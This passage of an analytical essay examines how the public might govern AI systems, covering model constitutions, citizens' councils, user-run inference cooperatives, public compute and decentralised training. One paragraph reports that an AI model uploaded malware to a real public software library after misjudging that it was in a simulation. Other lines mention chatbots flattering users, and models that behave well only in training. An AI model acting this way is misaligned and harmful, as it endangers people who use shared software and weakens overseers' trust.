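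OpenAI didn't restore GPT-4o to free users, and the reprieve for paying users lasted about six months. On 29 January 2026 the company gave fifteen days' notice that it would remove the model from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February. It explained that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Since ChatGPT had hundreds of millions of users, that was still several hundred thousand people.

The protest worked because it was sudden and because the people angriest about the change included subscribers who could cancel. By January far fewer people were using the model, and they had no formal right to invoke. It is less clear that they should have had a veto. GPT-4o had a reputation for flattering people, and a vote among its most devoted users would probably have kept it, whatever its effect on them. Ovadya and colleagues list changes to models on which many people depend, economically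 or emotionally, among the decisions that might reasonably be made democratically. The process they have in mind would also include people who are not attached to the model.

### Drawing lots

Random selection deals with low turnout by asking fewer people. A true random sample of 1,000 estimates the opinion of a billion users to within about three percentage points, 19 times out of 20. That margin can't be calculated for the 668,872 people who voted on Facebook, because they selected themselves. A small group can also spend weeks on a question that a voter would give five minutes, and each member has a good reason to do the reading, because one voice in a hundred can affect the result.

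Governments have tried involving the public in writing rules. Fortune (2023) cites French conventions on climate and end-of-life care, and Irish citizens' assemblies on marriage equality and abortion, which led to successful referendums and changes to the constitution. The Irish assemblies made recommendations for voters to decide on, so the authority for the changes came from an existing constitutional procedure. No comparable procedure exists for an AI company's rules.

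Frazier proposes a People's AI Constitution Council, a representative group of 100 Americans who would choose, but not draft, three constitutions for AI models. A company that wanted federal contracts would have to train its models on one of the three. Council members would serve two-year terms after three months of instruction in how AI works. AI companies, research organisations and any member of the public who gathered 100,000 signatures could submit candidate constitutions. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre would assess the candidates and could recall the Council if new capabilities made a constitution inadequate.

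Federal contracts are lucrative, so the incentive is real, and three constitutions leave some room for disagreement. But a company could sell the government a model that follows a Council constitution and sell everyone else a different one. Anthropic already supplies agencies with a separate version of Claude. Frazier expects large firms and non-profits to prefer models that meet the federal standard. They may, but nothing would require them to.

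The Council would also depend on the executive branch, which signs the contracts. The testing centre that helps to train its members belongs to the department that cut off access to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. A government that disliked the Council's choices could influence the teaching materials or buy from someone else, so it might not need to abolish the Council.

With only a hundred seats, a purely random draw would also have a 37% chance of leaving out a group that makes up 1% of the population. Organisers can reserve places for particular groups, but then they have to decide which groups. People can decline to serve, and more will do so when service means three months of instruction and two years of meetings. Those who accept may therefore be unusually interested in AI or have more free time than most.

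In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) calls for a global citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. That independence would protect it from the pressures on Frazier's Council, but no one would have to obey it. Landemore accepts this in her other essay and compares the result to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which governments have found embarrassing to ignore. That kind of pressure took decades to build, which may be too slow for AI companies that replace their models several times a year.

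### A rule is not yet behaviour

Even a company that adopted the public's rules in full might not get a model that follows them. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of whether their model obeyed its constitution, and inferred the rules' influence from bias scores and sample answers. The following year, *C3AI* (2025) observed that nobody had yet investigated how closely such a model follows a specific principle.

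Anthropic's constitution includes hard constraints that Claude should never break. In 2026, the company disclosed that its Mythos 5 model had uploaded malware to a real public software library after wrongly concluding that it was working in a simulated internet. The malware was removed within an hour. Better wording would not have prevented the upload, because the model had misjudged its situation. Neerav Kingsland, of Anthropic's internal think tank, told a Harvard audience in September that he would not claim Claude follows the constitution every time, the Harvard Gazette reported. However, *A New Research Agenda for AI Constitutionalism* (Frazier, 2026) cites very low reported rates of misbehaviour in Anthropic's latest models as a sign that training on written values works.

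Rules also conflict, and the 95 public ideas came with no order of priority, so the model had to balance them itself. An assistant that must be both honest and kind will sometimes have to choose between the two, and whoever trains it influences that choice through the examples it learns from. Participants could agree on every principle and still disagree about most of the hard cases.

OpenAI gives several reasons why its models depart from its Model Spec. Training can lag behind a new rule or accidentally teach the opposite, it can't cover every situation, and a model may behave well in training for reasons that don't carry over to new situations. In March 2026 the company published test scenarios that anyone can use to compare a model's answers with the Spec. It also noted that the Spec describes only the model, while the product includes memory, monitoring and other layers. OpenAI would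 still control those layers even if the public wrote the entire Spec.

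## Can users own and run an AI service?

People who run an AI service themselves also control the layers that a published rulebook leaves with the company. They can do this without a frontier laboratory by running an open-weight model on chips they own or rent.

### Why a group can afford to run a model

A group that trains its own model pays a fixed cost, F, before anyone can use it. If n members split that cost, and each then makes u requests at c dollars a request, each member pays

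F/n + c × u.

If training a model costs $10 million, a small sum by the standards of the leading companies, a group of 1,000 members needs $10,000 from each before anyone can use it. A group that starts from published weights has almost no fixed cost F, so each member pays about c × u, the cost of their own use, whether the group has 50 members or 50,000. Such a group can start small, and its members lose little if it fails.

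A group that leases its own chips still has some fixed cost, because it pays for them even at night, when hardly anyone is using them. Small groups can avoid this by buying answers from a hosting company, which keeps its chips busy with many customers' requests. This is why Schneider (2026), in *From AI rabbit holes to a warm den*, identifies inference as a part of AI that suits a cooperative, though he notes that larger groups still get better value.

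Members could also share computers they already own. Co/core, an experimental cooperative, lets one member's machine answer another's requests and keeps a public record of finished jobs. Graze, which developed it, warned that only one exchange was running and that nobody should trust it with confidential work. Belshaw and Watson (*FIELD STATION experiment #001, revised*, 2026) had planned to test co/core with a group, but in September they switched to software that runs one model across a roomful of computers because they wanted something smaller that people could try together. Their decision is therefore weak evidence against co/core.

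### The Inference Cooperative

Nathan Schneider, a media scholar at the University of Colorado Boulder, registered the Inference Cooperative's web address in late September 2026. He assembled the service from open-source tools with the help of an AI agent and had a basic chat assistant working within a day or two.

Members of the Inference Cooperative choose what to pay, from $5 a month, and many pay $15, according to its website. Every member gets a vote and the same $15 monthly credit, which covers both the chat app and the interface for connecting other software. Members who run out can buy more credit, which never expires.

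Equal credit for unequal dues works only if some members use less than they pay for. If half of them pay $5 and half pay $15, the average is $10. Assuming a dollar of credit costs the cooperative a dollar, it breaks even if members use no more than two-thirds of their credit on average. The arrangement deliberately departs from Ostrom's principle that costs should match benefits, which Baggio and colleagues found to be among the principles most closely tied to success. Extra credit restores the match for the heaviest users. The cooperative expects to need to change the scale as usage grows, and it leaves that decision to the members.

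The cooperative rents its models. Members pick a model and a host each time they chat, depending on whether they care most about privacy, renewable power or public development. The privacy option uses encrypted enclaves, protected areas of a chip whose contents even the cooperative can't read. Inference Cooperative's *Agentic systems* names two hosts, GreenPT and Tinfoil, and two model families, GLM and DeepSeek, that the cooperative's own software agents may use. Chinese companies developed both families. GreenPT advertises European servers and renewable power, while Tinfoil specialises in enclaves.

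Schneider's preliminary charter gave him all the power but required that to change once there were 50 members, which took about a month. The members then agreed to a new charter that lets them adopt binding policies and dismiss him as general manager. Since he had all the power until then, he could presumably have rewritten that requirement before the fiftieth member joined, but he kept to it. Anthropic dropped its promise to pause before keeping it could have required much sacrifice. Schneider's commitment was much easier to keep, though, because he was giving up control of a month-old service with 50 members.

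Members also vote on practical matters. On 25 November they approved the remit of a group that looks for better chips and hosts. Any member can join, and the group must send out a monthly update, according to Inference Cooperative's *Compute Working Group*. It can only propose changes, because any change to the computing infrastructure needs the members' approval. If members don't agree on any of its proposals, the group goes dormant until there is demand for it. Members' votes are binding, which is level 3 on the scale that Ovadya and colleagues devised, and they cover matters that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI put to the public. With a few dozen voters, each member's vote also has a real chance of deciding the result, which was never true in Facebook's votes.

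Day-to-day control is more concentrated. Four AI agents do much of the routine work. The most powerful, Inferencebot, monitors the service, handles memberships, edits documents and holds the credentials for most of the cooperative's software. It takes instructions only from the general manager and one other named account. The cooperative gives full control of the server to a person, not an agent, and limits each of the other three agents to $5 of model spending every 30 days. The gateway that carries their requests enforces this limit, so it doesn't depend on the agents' compliance.

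These are sensible precautions against a rogue agent, but they don't deal with a manager who is reluctant to give up control. Members who dismissed him would still need whoever holds the keys to hand them over. The cooperative is legally a project of Metagov, a nonprofit that studies online governance and acts as its fiscal sponsor, which normally means lending a project its legal status and holding its money. Schneider sits on Metagov's board, so although the members can replace him as manager, they would still depend on an organisation he helps to run.

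### Public AI and Apertus

The Public AI Inference Utility opened in September 2025 to give people access to models that public institutions had built. It is also tied to Metagov. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Public AI Inference Utility* lists Metagov as its parent organisation, and Schneider, in *An ant on sticks*, calls Metagov its fiscal sponsor and mentions advising the founders of a consumer cooperative for its users. The two services are therefore not independent tests of the same idea. Public AI describes itself as a nonprofit and invites anyone to improve its open-source code, but contributing code is not the same as having a vote.

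Outside organisations supply the computing power. When recruiting them in *Become an Inference Partner*, Public AI promised to show that public AI could work "outside the orbit of big tech". Its partners now include Amazon Web Services and Intel, alongside smaller hosts such as Exoscale. The utility may well have needed them to serve a whole country, but a user who joined to avoid Amazon has reason to ask who approved the partnership.

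The utility's best-known model is Apertus, which two Swiss public universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, built with the national supercomputing centre, CSCS. The first version came with either 8 billion or 70 billion parameters, or weights. The team trained it on 15 trillion words and word fragments from over 1,000 languages, and 40% of the data was not in English, according to PCtipp's *Schweizer KI-Sprachmodell Apertus ist verfügbar*. The Swiss AI Initiative publishes the training data, code, methods and alignment principles along with the weights, so outsiders can study both how the model was made and how it behaves. Version 1.5 followed in July 2026.

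Apertus reaches most of its users through other companies. The telecommunications company Swisscom sells access to businesses. In September, the Swiss privacy company Proton announced that it was adding Apertus to its assistant Lumo, which has millions of users. According to Moneycab's *Proton will Apertus in seinen KI-Assistenten integrieren*, Lumo users who agree can send anonymised comments on the answers to the researchers, who had no feedback from everyday use before this.

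| | Inference Cooperative | Public AI Inference Utility | Apertus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns it | Members run it; Metagov is the legal sponsor | A nonprofit under Metagov | EPFL, ETH Zurich and CSCS, under a licence that lets anyone copy and change it |
| Who pays | Members, through dues and extra credit | Partners supply the computing power | Public research institutions, with Swisscom as a partner |
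| Who uses it | More than 50 members | Members of the public, in Switzerland and abroad | Customers of Lumo, Swisscom and other services |
| Who can change the rules | Members, by vote | The nonprofit's team; anyone can propose code | The researchers for the next version; anyone for their own copy |

The cooperative's members have the most say in running their service but the least influence over model training. The Swiss researchers decide how to train Apertus, and people who use it in Lumo can only send them comments.

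### Open models and shared control

In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code*, Schneider and two colleagues distinguish four things that people call democratising AI: wider use, public participation in development, shared benefits, and joint governance. Releasing a model's weights mostly widens use, because the developer still decides on the data, aims and tests for the next version.

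Publishing everything, as the Apertus team does, helps more. Outsiders can check whether the developers followed their own principles, and with enough money they could train a new model on the same data, but the developers still don't have to listen to them.

Shares in a company don't guarantee control, because they can pay a dividend without carrying a vote. In 2026 Sam Altman and Senator Bernie Sanders each backed some form of public ownership stake in AI companies. B Cavello of the Aspen Institute, a policy organisation, told Mother Jones that relying on such stakes would be like accepting that the public are "just going to be passengers on this ride".

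### What became of BLOOM

A few projects have let many people help train a model. The largest early one was BigScience, which released its model BLOOM in July 2022. More than 1,000 researchers took part, mostly as volunteers. Hugging Face coordinated them, and French public bodies granted time on a supercomputer near Paris. BLOOM had 176 billion parameters and covered 46 human languages and 13 programming languages.

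Working groups made most of the decisions, each on its own subject, such as data, model design or evaluation. *BLOOM*, the model's technical paper (Le Scao, Fan et al., 2022), describes how the project chose its languages. The organisers began with eight widely spoken languages and sought out fluent speakers. Any group of three or more participants fluent in another language could then add it, if they agreed to choose the sources and guide the processing. People earned influence by doing the work, which is one way to keep a large volunteer project from being overwhelmed by opinions. The designers had less freedom over the model's size, which had to fit the limited number of chip hours in the grant.

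After the release, some participants trained a version that followed instructions better. Hugging Face and the software company ServiceNow then led BigCode, a follow-up project that built models for programming. But BigScience never trained a successor to BLOOM. The volunteers had organised around one training run, and once that and the grant had ended, they had much less to decide together. Their licence banned certain harmful uses, but they had no practical way to enforce it against someone who had downloaded a copy.

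In April, the AI Alliance (2026), a coalition of more than 200 organisations, launched Project Tapestry so that institutions in many countries could train a shared open model together while each keeps its own data. Each could then adapt the model to its own laws, languages and values. The project was still moving from design to construction at its launch, so it has yet to show that institutions with different aims can agree on what the shared model should learn. Organisations join Tapestry through a separate agreement, even if they already belong to the Alliance.

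### When votes are for sale

Some online groups try to automate shared control through a token-voting organisation, often called a DAO (decentralised autonomous organisation). Members hold digital tokens, usually vote in proportion to how many they have, and let software on a blockchain carry out the result. This is attractive for governing an AI service because no manager can ignore a vote that the software carries out, and the organisation's money doesn't depend on one person's bank account.

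But anyone can buy more votes. Chainalysis, a blockchain analysis company, examined ten major DAOs in *Dissecting the DAO* (2022) and found that in several of them fewer than 1% of holders had 90% of the voting power. Turnout can be low too. In October 2020 the first formal vote at Uniswap, a cryptocurrency exchange, was on a proposal to lower the threshold. The proposal needed 40 million votes in favour, or 4% of all existing tokens, and failed with about 39.6 million, although hardly anyone voted against it. Many tokens had not yet reached their eventual owners, so turnout among people who could have voted was higher than 4%.

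A few people can also keep control regardless of who holds the tokens. The Interfold, a project for computing on encrypted data, disclosed that any three of five key-holders can exercise all its administrative powers, including spending and penalties. Its DAO owned neither the code nor the trademarks, according to Blockworks' *The Interfold Token Transparency Filing*. This is one young project, and a small group that can act quickly may be a sensible safeguard at first. Still, its token holders have less power than the members of the Inference Cooperative, which has no blockchain.

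Automatic enforcement would not help much with an AI service. Software can move a DAO's funds after a vote, but the model runs on a hosting company's chips. If token holders vote to change the system prompt, somebody with access to the server still has to change it. A service with one vote per member and elected or removable managers therefore loses little by lacking automatic enforcement, and nobody can buy a majority of its votes.

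### What the members can't choose

A cooperative can choose among models, but it had no part in making them. Schneider admits that the ones his cooperative uses are "still stained by stolen data and dirty energy". Members can switch to a publicly developed model such as Apertus if they accept that it does some things less well. They can also write a new system prompt or pay for further training, but they can't find out what a Chinese company put into its training data unless the company tells them.

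They have little bargaining power over their hosts either. If 50 members used all their credit, the cooperative would spend $750 a month, too little to make a hosting company rewrite its policies. Schneider hopes to ask hosts for more as the cooperative's purchasing power grows.

A cooperative's models may also lag behind the best. In June, Schneider judged in *An inference cooperative for academic AI* that open-weight models were often only months behind the frontier and good enough for most students and researchers. That is probably right for everyday writing and study. But users who need the strongest coding agent will keep paying Anthropic or OpenAI, perhaps while also using the cooperative, so the people with the most at stake in frontier models may be the least likely to join.

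The same proposal for a university cooperative raises the question of who is responsible when a model harms somebody. Chatbots have made factual errors, flattered users and in some cases encouraged suicide. A university that buys from a company can try to pass liability on to the seller, but a cooperative may have to bear it itself. Schneider suggests allowing only approved uses, which would reduce the risk but also rule out the casual questions that make a general assistant useful.

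Published weights have one advantage, though, because nobody can recall them. When OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, its users had nowhere else to run it. If GreenPT stopped offering GLM 5.3, the cooperative could look for another host with the same weights. Cavello wants AI that people can build on without worrying that "suddenly everything is revoked", and for that purpose a slightly weaker model that the members can keep may be the better choice. But a member whom the cooperative expels for running scams can also run the same model elsewhere the same day.

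### The cooperative against the five tests

The cooperative's members have the most control over its rules. They can read its charter and policies, change them by binding vote and dismiss the person who applies them. This control extends to how the service is run, but the model's values were already in the weights the cooperative adopted.

Members know more than ChatGPT's users do about which model they are using, because they choose the model and the host themselves. They still have to trust the host to run the stated model, unless the technical proofs that some hosts offer are good enough.

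Members do most of the monitoring. Some are cybersecurity experts, much of the documentation is public, and members report faults and contribute fixes. But nobody else can read the conversations of members who choose the enclaves, so nobody can check those logs for misuse or for signs that the model has started to behave oddly. Giving up this oversight for privacy is reasonable for 50 people who more or less know one another, but it would be harder to defend with 50,000.

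The members have few but severe sanctions. They can dismiss the manager or move to another host, though the host would hardly notice the loss. Their only sanction against the companies that trained the models is to use a different model.

Continuity is the weakest point for now. The cooperative is about two months old, and its founder is also its manager and sits on its sponsor's board. Schneider counts on American nonprofit law to keep it from being sold for profit. He has reason to worry, because Visa began as a cooperative of banks and later passed to investors, although the Associated Press has remained a newspaper cooperative since the nineteenth century. Platform Cooperativism Consortium's *Nov 5* (2026) announces a talk by a researcher who argues that community-owned AI stays democratic only if its funding, governance and infrastructure protect it from corporate capture. The Inference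 Cooperative covers its costs with dues and can change hosts, which is a better start than depending on a temporary grant. But it has not yet had to replace its manager, raise its prices or refuse a large donor.

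## Does concentrated computing power rule out shared governance?

Members of the Inference Cooperative can dismiss their manager and switch hosts, but they don't own the chips at any host they use. A handful of companies own most of the world's AI chips, and they could refuse to rent them out, raise the price, or build far better models than any group of users could afford.

### Who owns the chips

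AI chips differ in speed, so analysts count them as the equivalent number of H100s, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that Google owned the equivalent of about 5 million H100s at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world's total. Epoch AI later calculated that Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71%, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%.

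Counting by location gives a similar result. Since 2022, 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, leaving about 18% for everyone else. (The ownership estimate for China excludes smuggled chips and counts chips by owner, wherever they are.) Chip supply is even more concentrated. Nvidia accounts for over 60% of total AI compute, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*.

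The companies that run the popular assistants often rent their chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s and Anthropic 1.2 million, with wide margins of error, and that both owned very little of this hardware. Google DeepMind used about 1.6 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceX's AI division 0.6 million. Together, the five used less than a third of the world's supply. Epoch AI concludes that most AI compute probably goes to uses other than frontier models, such as choosing which posts and advertisements people see.

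The large cloud companies are still adding computing power. Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to $740 billion of capital spending for the year. In April, Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) had put the expected AI spending of all the large cloud companies at nearly $700 billion. According to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*, spending at the five largest was growing by about 70% a year, while the cash from their businesses was growing by 23%. Some were therefore already selling shares and bonds to pay for it. If they overbuild, small groups may be able to rent spare chips cheaply, but that is too uncertain to base a cooperative on.

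### Easy to govern, and easy to own

In 2024 Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues argued that governments can control compute more easily than the other ingredients of AI, for four reasons:

- Large clusters are detectable. OpenAI's data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for about 1.5 million American homes.
- Chips are excludable. A seller can withhold a chip, whereas a published training method is available to everyone.
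- Chips are countable, so a law can apply above a stated amount of compute.
- Few companies make them, so a government needs the cooperation of only a few.

These properties would also help a jointly run body backed by law. For instance, it could count chips and charge a levy on compute to pay for oversight. But these properties help the owner first, because a company that can shut people out so easily has much less reason to bargain with them than fishers or pumpers had.

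Even a powerful government loses track of some chips. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China, yet Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in the equivalent of 660,000 H100s by the end of 2025, or about 3% of the world's stock, with a plausible range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Trade records suggest that some came through Malaysia. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of these exports. Export controls can still limit who trains the largest models despite smuggling on this scale, but they won't stop a determined group from getting enough chips to train a smaller one.

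### What a million members could buy

Suppose a cooperative grew to a million members, each paying $15 a month. Its yearly income would be

1,000,000 × $15 × 12 = $180 million.

Poleg reports in *The price of the frontier* that the most expensive training runs now cost hundreds of millions of dollars, about ten times as much as in 2023. Epoch AI had earlier forecast that they would pass $1 billion by 2027.

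The final training run is also only the last step in developing a model. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs for the models it released. The rest went to experiments, artificial training data and unreleased models. Two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research compute when they went public, so the cooperative's income can be compared with those figures too.

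| Expense | Cost | How far $180 million goes |
|---|---|---|
| Building a one-gigawatt data centre | $38 billion | Under 0.5% of it |
| Anthropic's compute and infrastructure, third quarter of 2026 | Nearly $10 billion | Less than two days |
| OpenAI's research compute, 2024 | $5 billion | 13 days |
| OpenAI's final training runs, 2024 | $500 million | 36% of them |
| Z.ai's research compute, one year | $216 million | 10 months |
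| MiniMax's research compute, one year | $141 million | 15 months |

The first two costs come from Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* and the others from Denain and Wu. The cooperative could also spread the cost of a data centre over its life. Epoch AI puts the annual cost at $8.5 million per megawatt, including electricity and staff, so $180 million would pay for about 21 megawatts. At OpenAI's ratio of chips to power, that would power roughly 19,000 H100s, or 1% of what OpenAI used.

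A million users can't match the leading laboratories, but in theory they could pay the research computing bill of a company like Z.ai, which develops the GLM models the Inference Cooperative now uses.

The cooperative would first have to pay for the computing power to answer its members' questions. OpenAI committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, which implies about $17 billion for 2025. About half of its 2025 compute went to serving around a billion users, or something like $8 per user for the year. Even if the cooperative's members used ten times as much as the average ChatGPT user, serving them would cost $80 million and leave $100 million for staff, research and other costs. The estimate is rough, since OpenAI buys in bulk and its average includes people who ask one question a week. Members who ran coding agents all day could use up the remaining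 $100 million.

Followers' costs may also understate what a cooperative would have to pay to catch up. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude to train its own models. Learning from a leader's answers lets a follower skip some of the leader's experiments, but a cooperative that kept to Anthropic's terms couldn't do the same. Denain and Wu found only mixed evidence that followers use a smaller share of their research compute on experiments. MiniMax put 23% into final runs, but Z.ai put in 12%, close to OpenAI's 10%.

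If the cooperative set aside a tenth of its dues for training, it would need 12 million members to match Z.ai's research compute and about 280 million to match OpenAI's in 2024. More than 100 million people already pay for ChatGPT. At $15 a month they would bring in $18 billion a year, so enough users are willing to pay. It would be harder to persuade them to switch to a service that would be worse for years while it caught up.

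### Public machines

Governments can provide compute without waiting for members to join. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2025) argue in *If open source is to win, it must go public* that governments should do so, because most people cannot use a model's weights without the means to run them. The paper groups public programmes by whether governments contract private companies, partner with universities and civic groups, steer corporations closely as China does, or run a service themselves.

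The US National AI Research Resource, which the National Science Foundation began as a pilot in January 2024, belongs to the first type. Companies and federal agencies contribute computing time, models and data, and researchers apply for a share. A federal task force had recommended $2.6 billion over six years and a committee of users to advise the operator. The pilot started much smaller and relied on donations, some from the companies whose dominance it was meant to offset. In 2025 the foundation began looking for an organisation to run a permanent operations centre.

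California's CalCompute has a better plan for representation, but it does not have a computer yet. A state law of September 2025 created a 14-member consortium to design a public computing cluster. Four seats go to universities and national laboratories, four to technical experts, three to labour organisations, and three to ethicists, consumer advocates and similar groups. The consortium has until 1 January 2027 to send its design to the legislature, but under the law even that work depends on the legislature funding it. The seats are for designing the cluster, and the people who eventually use it may not get any.

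Europe has the most hardware. EuroHPC, a joint body of the European Union and participating countries, buys supercomputers. By October 2025 it had selected 19 "AI factories", centres that combine computing time with technical help for start-ups and researchers. Small requests for computing time can be approved quickly, while reviewers choose among competing large ones. EuroHPC's largest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips, roughly 2% of what Anthropic was using three months after JUPITER opened. That is still enough for serious work. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes pretraining a model of about a trillion parameters on shared European public machines, which engineers had thought unfeasible.

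The European Commission's planned "gigafactories" would be much larger, with about 100,000 of the latest chips each. If each chip counts as two and a half H100s, one gigafactory would have about a seventh of the compute that OpenAI used at the end of 2025. GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren't* reports that French President Emmanuel Macron has invited India, Brazil, Canada and the Gulf states to pool computing power with Europe. It also cites an estimate that independence in cloud computing and AI would cost Europe close to $600 billion over a decade, less than the amount four American companies planned to spend in 2026.

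More public chips would not give users more say. Representatives of the EU and its member countries govern EuroHPC, and the scientists and companies that use it can advise them. Applicants get computing time for a project, as BigScience did, and must apply again when it runs out. Tan and colleagues write that "access is not governance" when they criticise commercial chatbots, and the point applies equally to a public supercomputer. They also note that grants sometimes pay for training but rarely for inference, so a public model can end up without a public service to run it. They cite examples such as the physics laboratory CERN to answer the objection that public projects are slow and open to capture. But CERN's members are governments, so its success is weak evidence that users could run something similar.

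B Cavello of the Aspen Institute told Mother Jones that the public should demand a fifth of each data centre for publicly accountable uses. In a one-gigawatt centre, that share would be worth about $1.7 billion a year based on Epoch AI's cost figures, more than nine times the income of the million-member cooperative. Local authorities have some bargaining power because data centres need local land and electricity. But someone would still have to decide who gets the reserved fifth, and Cavello's proposal leaves that open.

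### Cloud companies as enforcers

A group that can't afford chips might get chip owners to enforce its rules. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) proposed in *Governing Through the Cloud* that governments use the companies that rent out compute as intermediaries, much as they use banks to detect money laundering. A cloud company could keep its customers' models secure, record who runs very large jobs, check that those customers meet the rules, and cut off the ones that don't. It wouldn't write the rules, so a legislature could leave that to a body that included users and outside experts.

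This would reach OpenAI and Anthropic quickly. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*. The penalties could also be graduated, which is difficult for most shared AI institutions. A cloud company could first refuse a developer extra chips for its next training run and leave the existing service alone. Only a serious or repeated breach would put the assistant and the people who depend on it at risk.

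The arrangement works badly for companies that own their chips. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX used just over half of the five leading developers' compute in December 2025, and each relied mostly on hardware its own corporate group owned, so Google, for example, would have to report on itself. Google also supplies Anthropic while competing with it, and SpaceX now rents capacity to both, so an enforcer might be tempted to be strict with a rival or lenient with a valuable customer.

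Cloud companies can measure how many chips a customer uses and for how long, which is enough to notice a huge training run. They can't tell whether a developer has changed a system prompt or weakened an answer without looking inside the customer's work, which customers pay them to keep private. Cloud enforcement therefore suits rules about training and release better than rules about an assistant's daily behaviour.

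### Training on other people's machines

Some groups want to do without large data centres by training a model over the internet on machines belonging to many owners. This is difficult because chips in a data centre exchange results through very fast cables after every small step of training, and home connections are far too slow for that.

Engineers have two main ways to divide training among participants, and can combine them. In data parallelism, each participant holds a complete copy of the model and trains it on different text. The participants work separately for a while, then exchange and merge compressed summaries of the most important changes. In pipeline parallelism, each participant holds only some of the model's layers and passes intermediate results to whoever holds the next ones, so a machine can contribute even if the whole model is too big for it.

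*Agora* (2026) describes how 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer graphics chips, trained Pluralis-8B, a model of 8.6 billion parameters, over 40 days. Anyone could join, and although machines kept dropping out, the model learned almost as fast as a reference run in an ordinary cluster. The project still ran a small set of its own machines.

Covenant-72B, with 72 billion parameters, was the largest model trained over the internet that its developers knew of in March 2026. *Covenant-72B* (2026) reports that it performs as well as models of similar size trained in central clusters. According to its Hugging Face page, it scored 67% on a test of general knowledge, compared with 66% for a 65-billion-parameter model trained in one place and 33% for an earlier internet-trained model a seventh the size of Covenant-72B.

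The amount of computing in a training run is roughly

6 × N × D operations,

where N is the number of parameters in use at once and D is the number of words and word fragments the model reads. Covenant-72B read 1.1 trillion, so its run took about 4.8 × 10²³ operations. Before that run, Epoch AI had found that the largest internet-trained models used about 1,000 times less compute than frontier models such as Grok 4. Covenant-72B used about 1.7 times as much as the biggest of them, so a gap of several hundred times remains, and newer frontier models have probably widened it.

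A conventional cluster and a generous donor make larger training runs possible. In September 2026, Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) announced a model that uses 23 billion of its 535 billion parameters at a time and trains on 18 trillion words and word fragments. By the same formula, that run is about five times the size of Covenant-72B's. The Marin project publishes its code, experiments and training logs as it goes, so outsiders can follow the training. It also publicly predicted the finished model's score on a standard benchmark, which outsiders can check. The foundation of Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, and his wife donated the compute. Marin is unusually transparent, but it may need another donation for its next large run.

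Contributing a machine to a training run over the internet doesn't bring much control either. The designers of Pluralis-8B and Covenant-72B chose the training text and model size, and contributors decided whether to take part. Thousands of independent machines can also depend on whoever controls the software that coordinates them. Covenant-72B's developers used Bittensor, a blockchain network that rewards people for contributing computing work. They later left because they had concluded that its governance was the opposite of what it advertised, according to the website Own Your Mind. That account reflects mainly one side of the dispute.

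### When nobody holds the whole model

Covenant-72B's weights are public, so anyone can have a complete copy. With pipeline parallelism, each participant could instead keep its own layers, and no one would assemble the full set. A group of institutions could get a similar result by encrypting the weights and dividing the key among themselves.

Either way, no single participant could quietly replace the model with a new version. A participant could still tamper with the layers it holds, so the others would need to keep duplicates of those layers and compare results. Whoever runs the app would still control the system prompt and filters, unless the group divided control of those too.

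Stopping the model becomes harder for the same reason. If n institutions hold parts of the key and any k of them together can run the model, it stops only when at least n − k + 1 refuse. If seven of ten institutions are needed, any four can halt the service, which makes it easy to stop but also easy to disrupt. If only four are needed, seven must refuse. A group that wants protection from one government would choose a low requirement and put the institutions in several countries, but it would then struggle to shut down a model that proved dangerous.

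Anthropic repaired Claude Fable 5's safeguards in about three weeks because it controlled the whole model. If a model were divided among institutions, enough of them would have to agree on a repair and install it, while people went on exploiting the gap. If the weights were public, anyone could ignore the repair. Epoch AI points out that many proposals for monitoring AI assume that training over the internet will stay far behind the frontier, because regulators can find a huge data centre much more easily than thousands of scattered machines. That assumption holds for now. If it fails, the protection that training over the internet gives users against a company or a government would also protect people whom almost everyone would want to stop.

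### What a group has to own

Owning chips matters less for shared governance than the ownership figures suggest. OpenAI and Anthropic run services for hundreds of millions of people on rented hardware, with long contracts and enough money to make suppliers want their business. What a group needs depends on what it wants to decide:

| Decision | Computing power needed |
|---|---|
| Which existing model to use, and its prompt, filters and records | Rented access |
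| How to adapt an open-weight model to the group's own rules | Rented access, for a short period |
| What goes into a new model from the start | Guaranteed access to thousands of chips for months, and many experiments first |
| Whether the service survives if a host or government withdraws | The group's own chips, or hosts in several countries |
| Whether a developer may release an update or retire a version | None, but a veto that the developer must obey |

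Apertus shows that public institutions can manage the third of these on a national supercomputer, though some distance behind the frontier. The fourth is the best reason to buy chips, but owners have to keep paying for replacements, which come from the same few suppliers. Epoch AI estimates that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $13 billion a year if the equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

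A veto is the only item in the table that would give users influence over a frontier model they already use, such as ChatGPT or Claude. Users could exercise one without owning chips, even if compute is concentrated. But a developer with its own weights and a reliable supply of compute has little reason to grant a veto voluntarily, and users have no chips to withhold as leverage.

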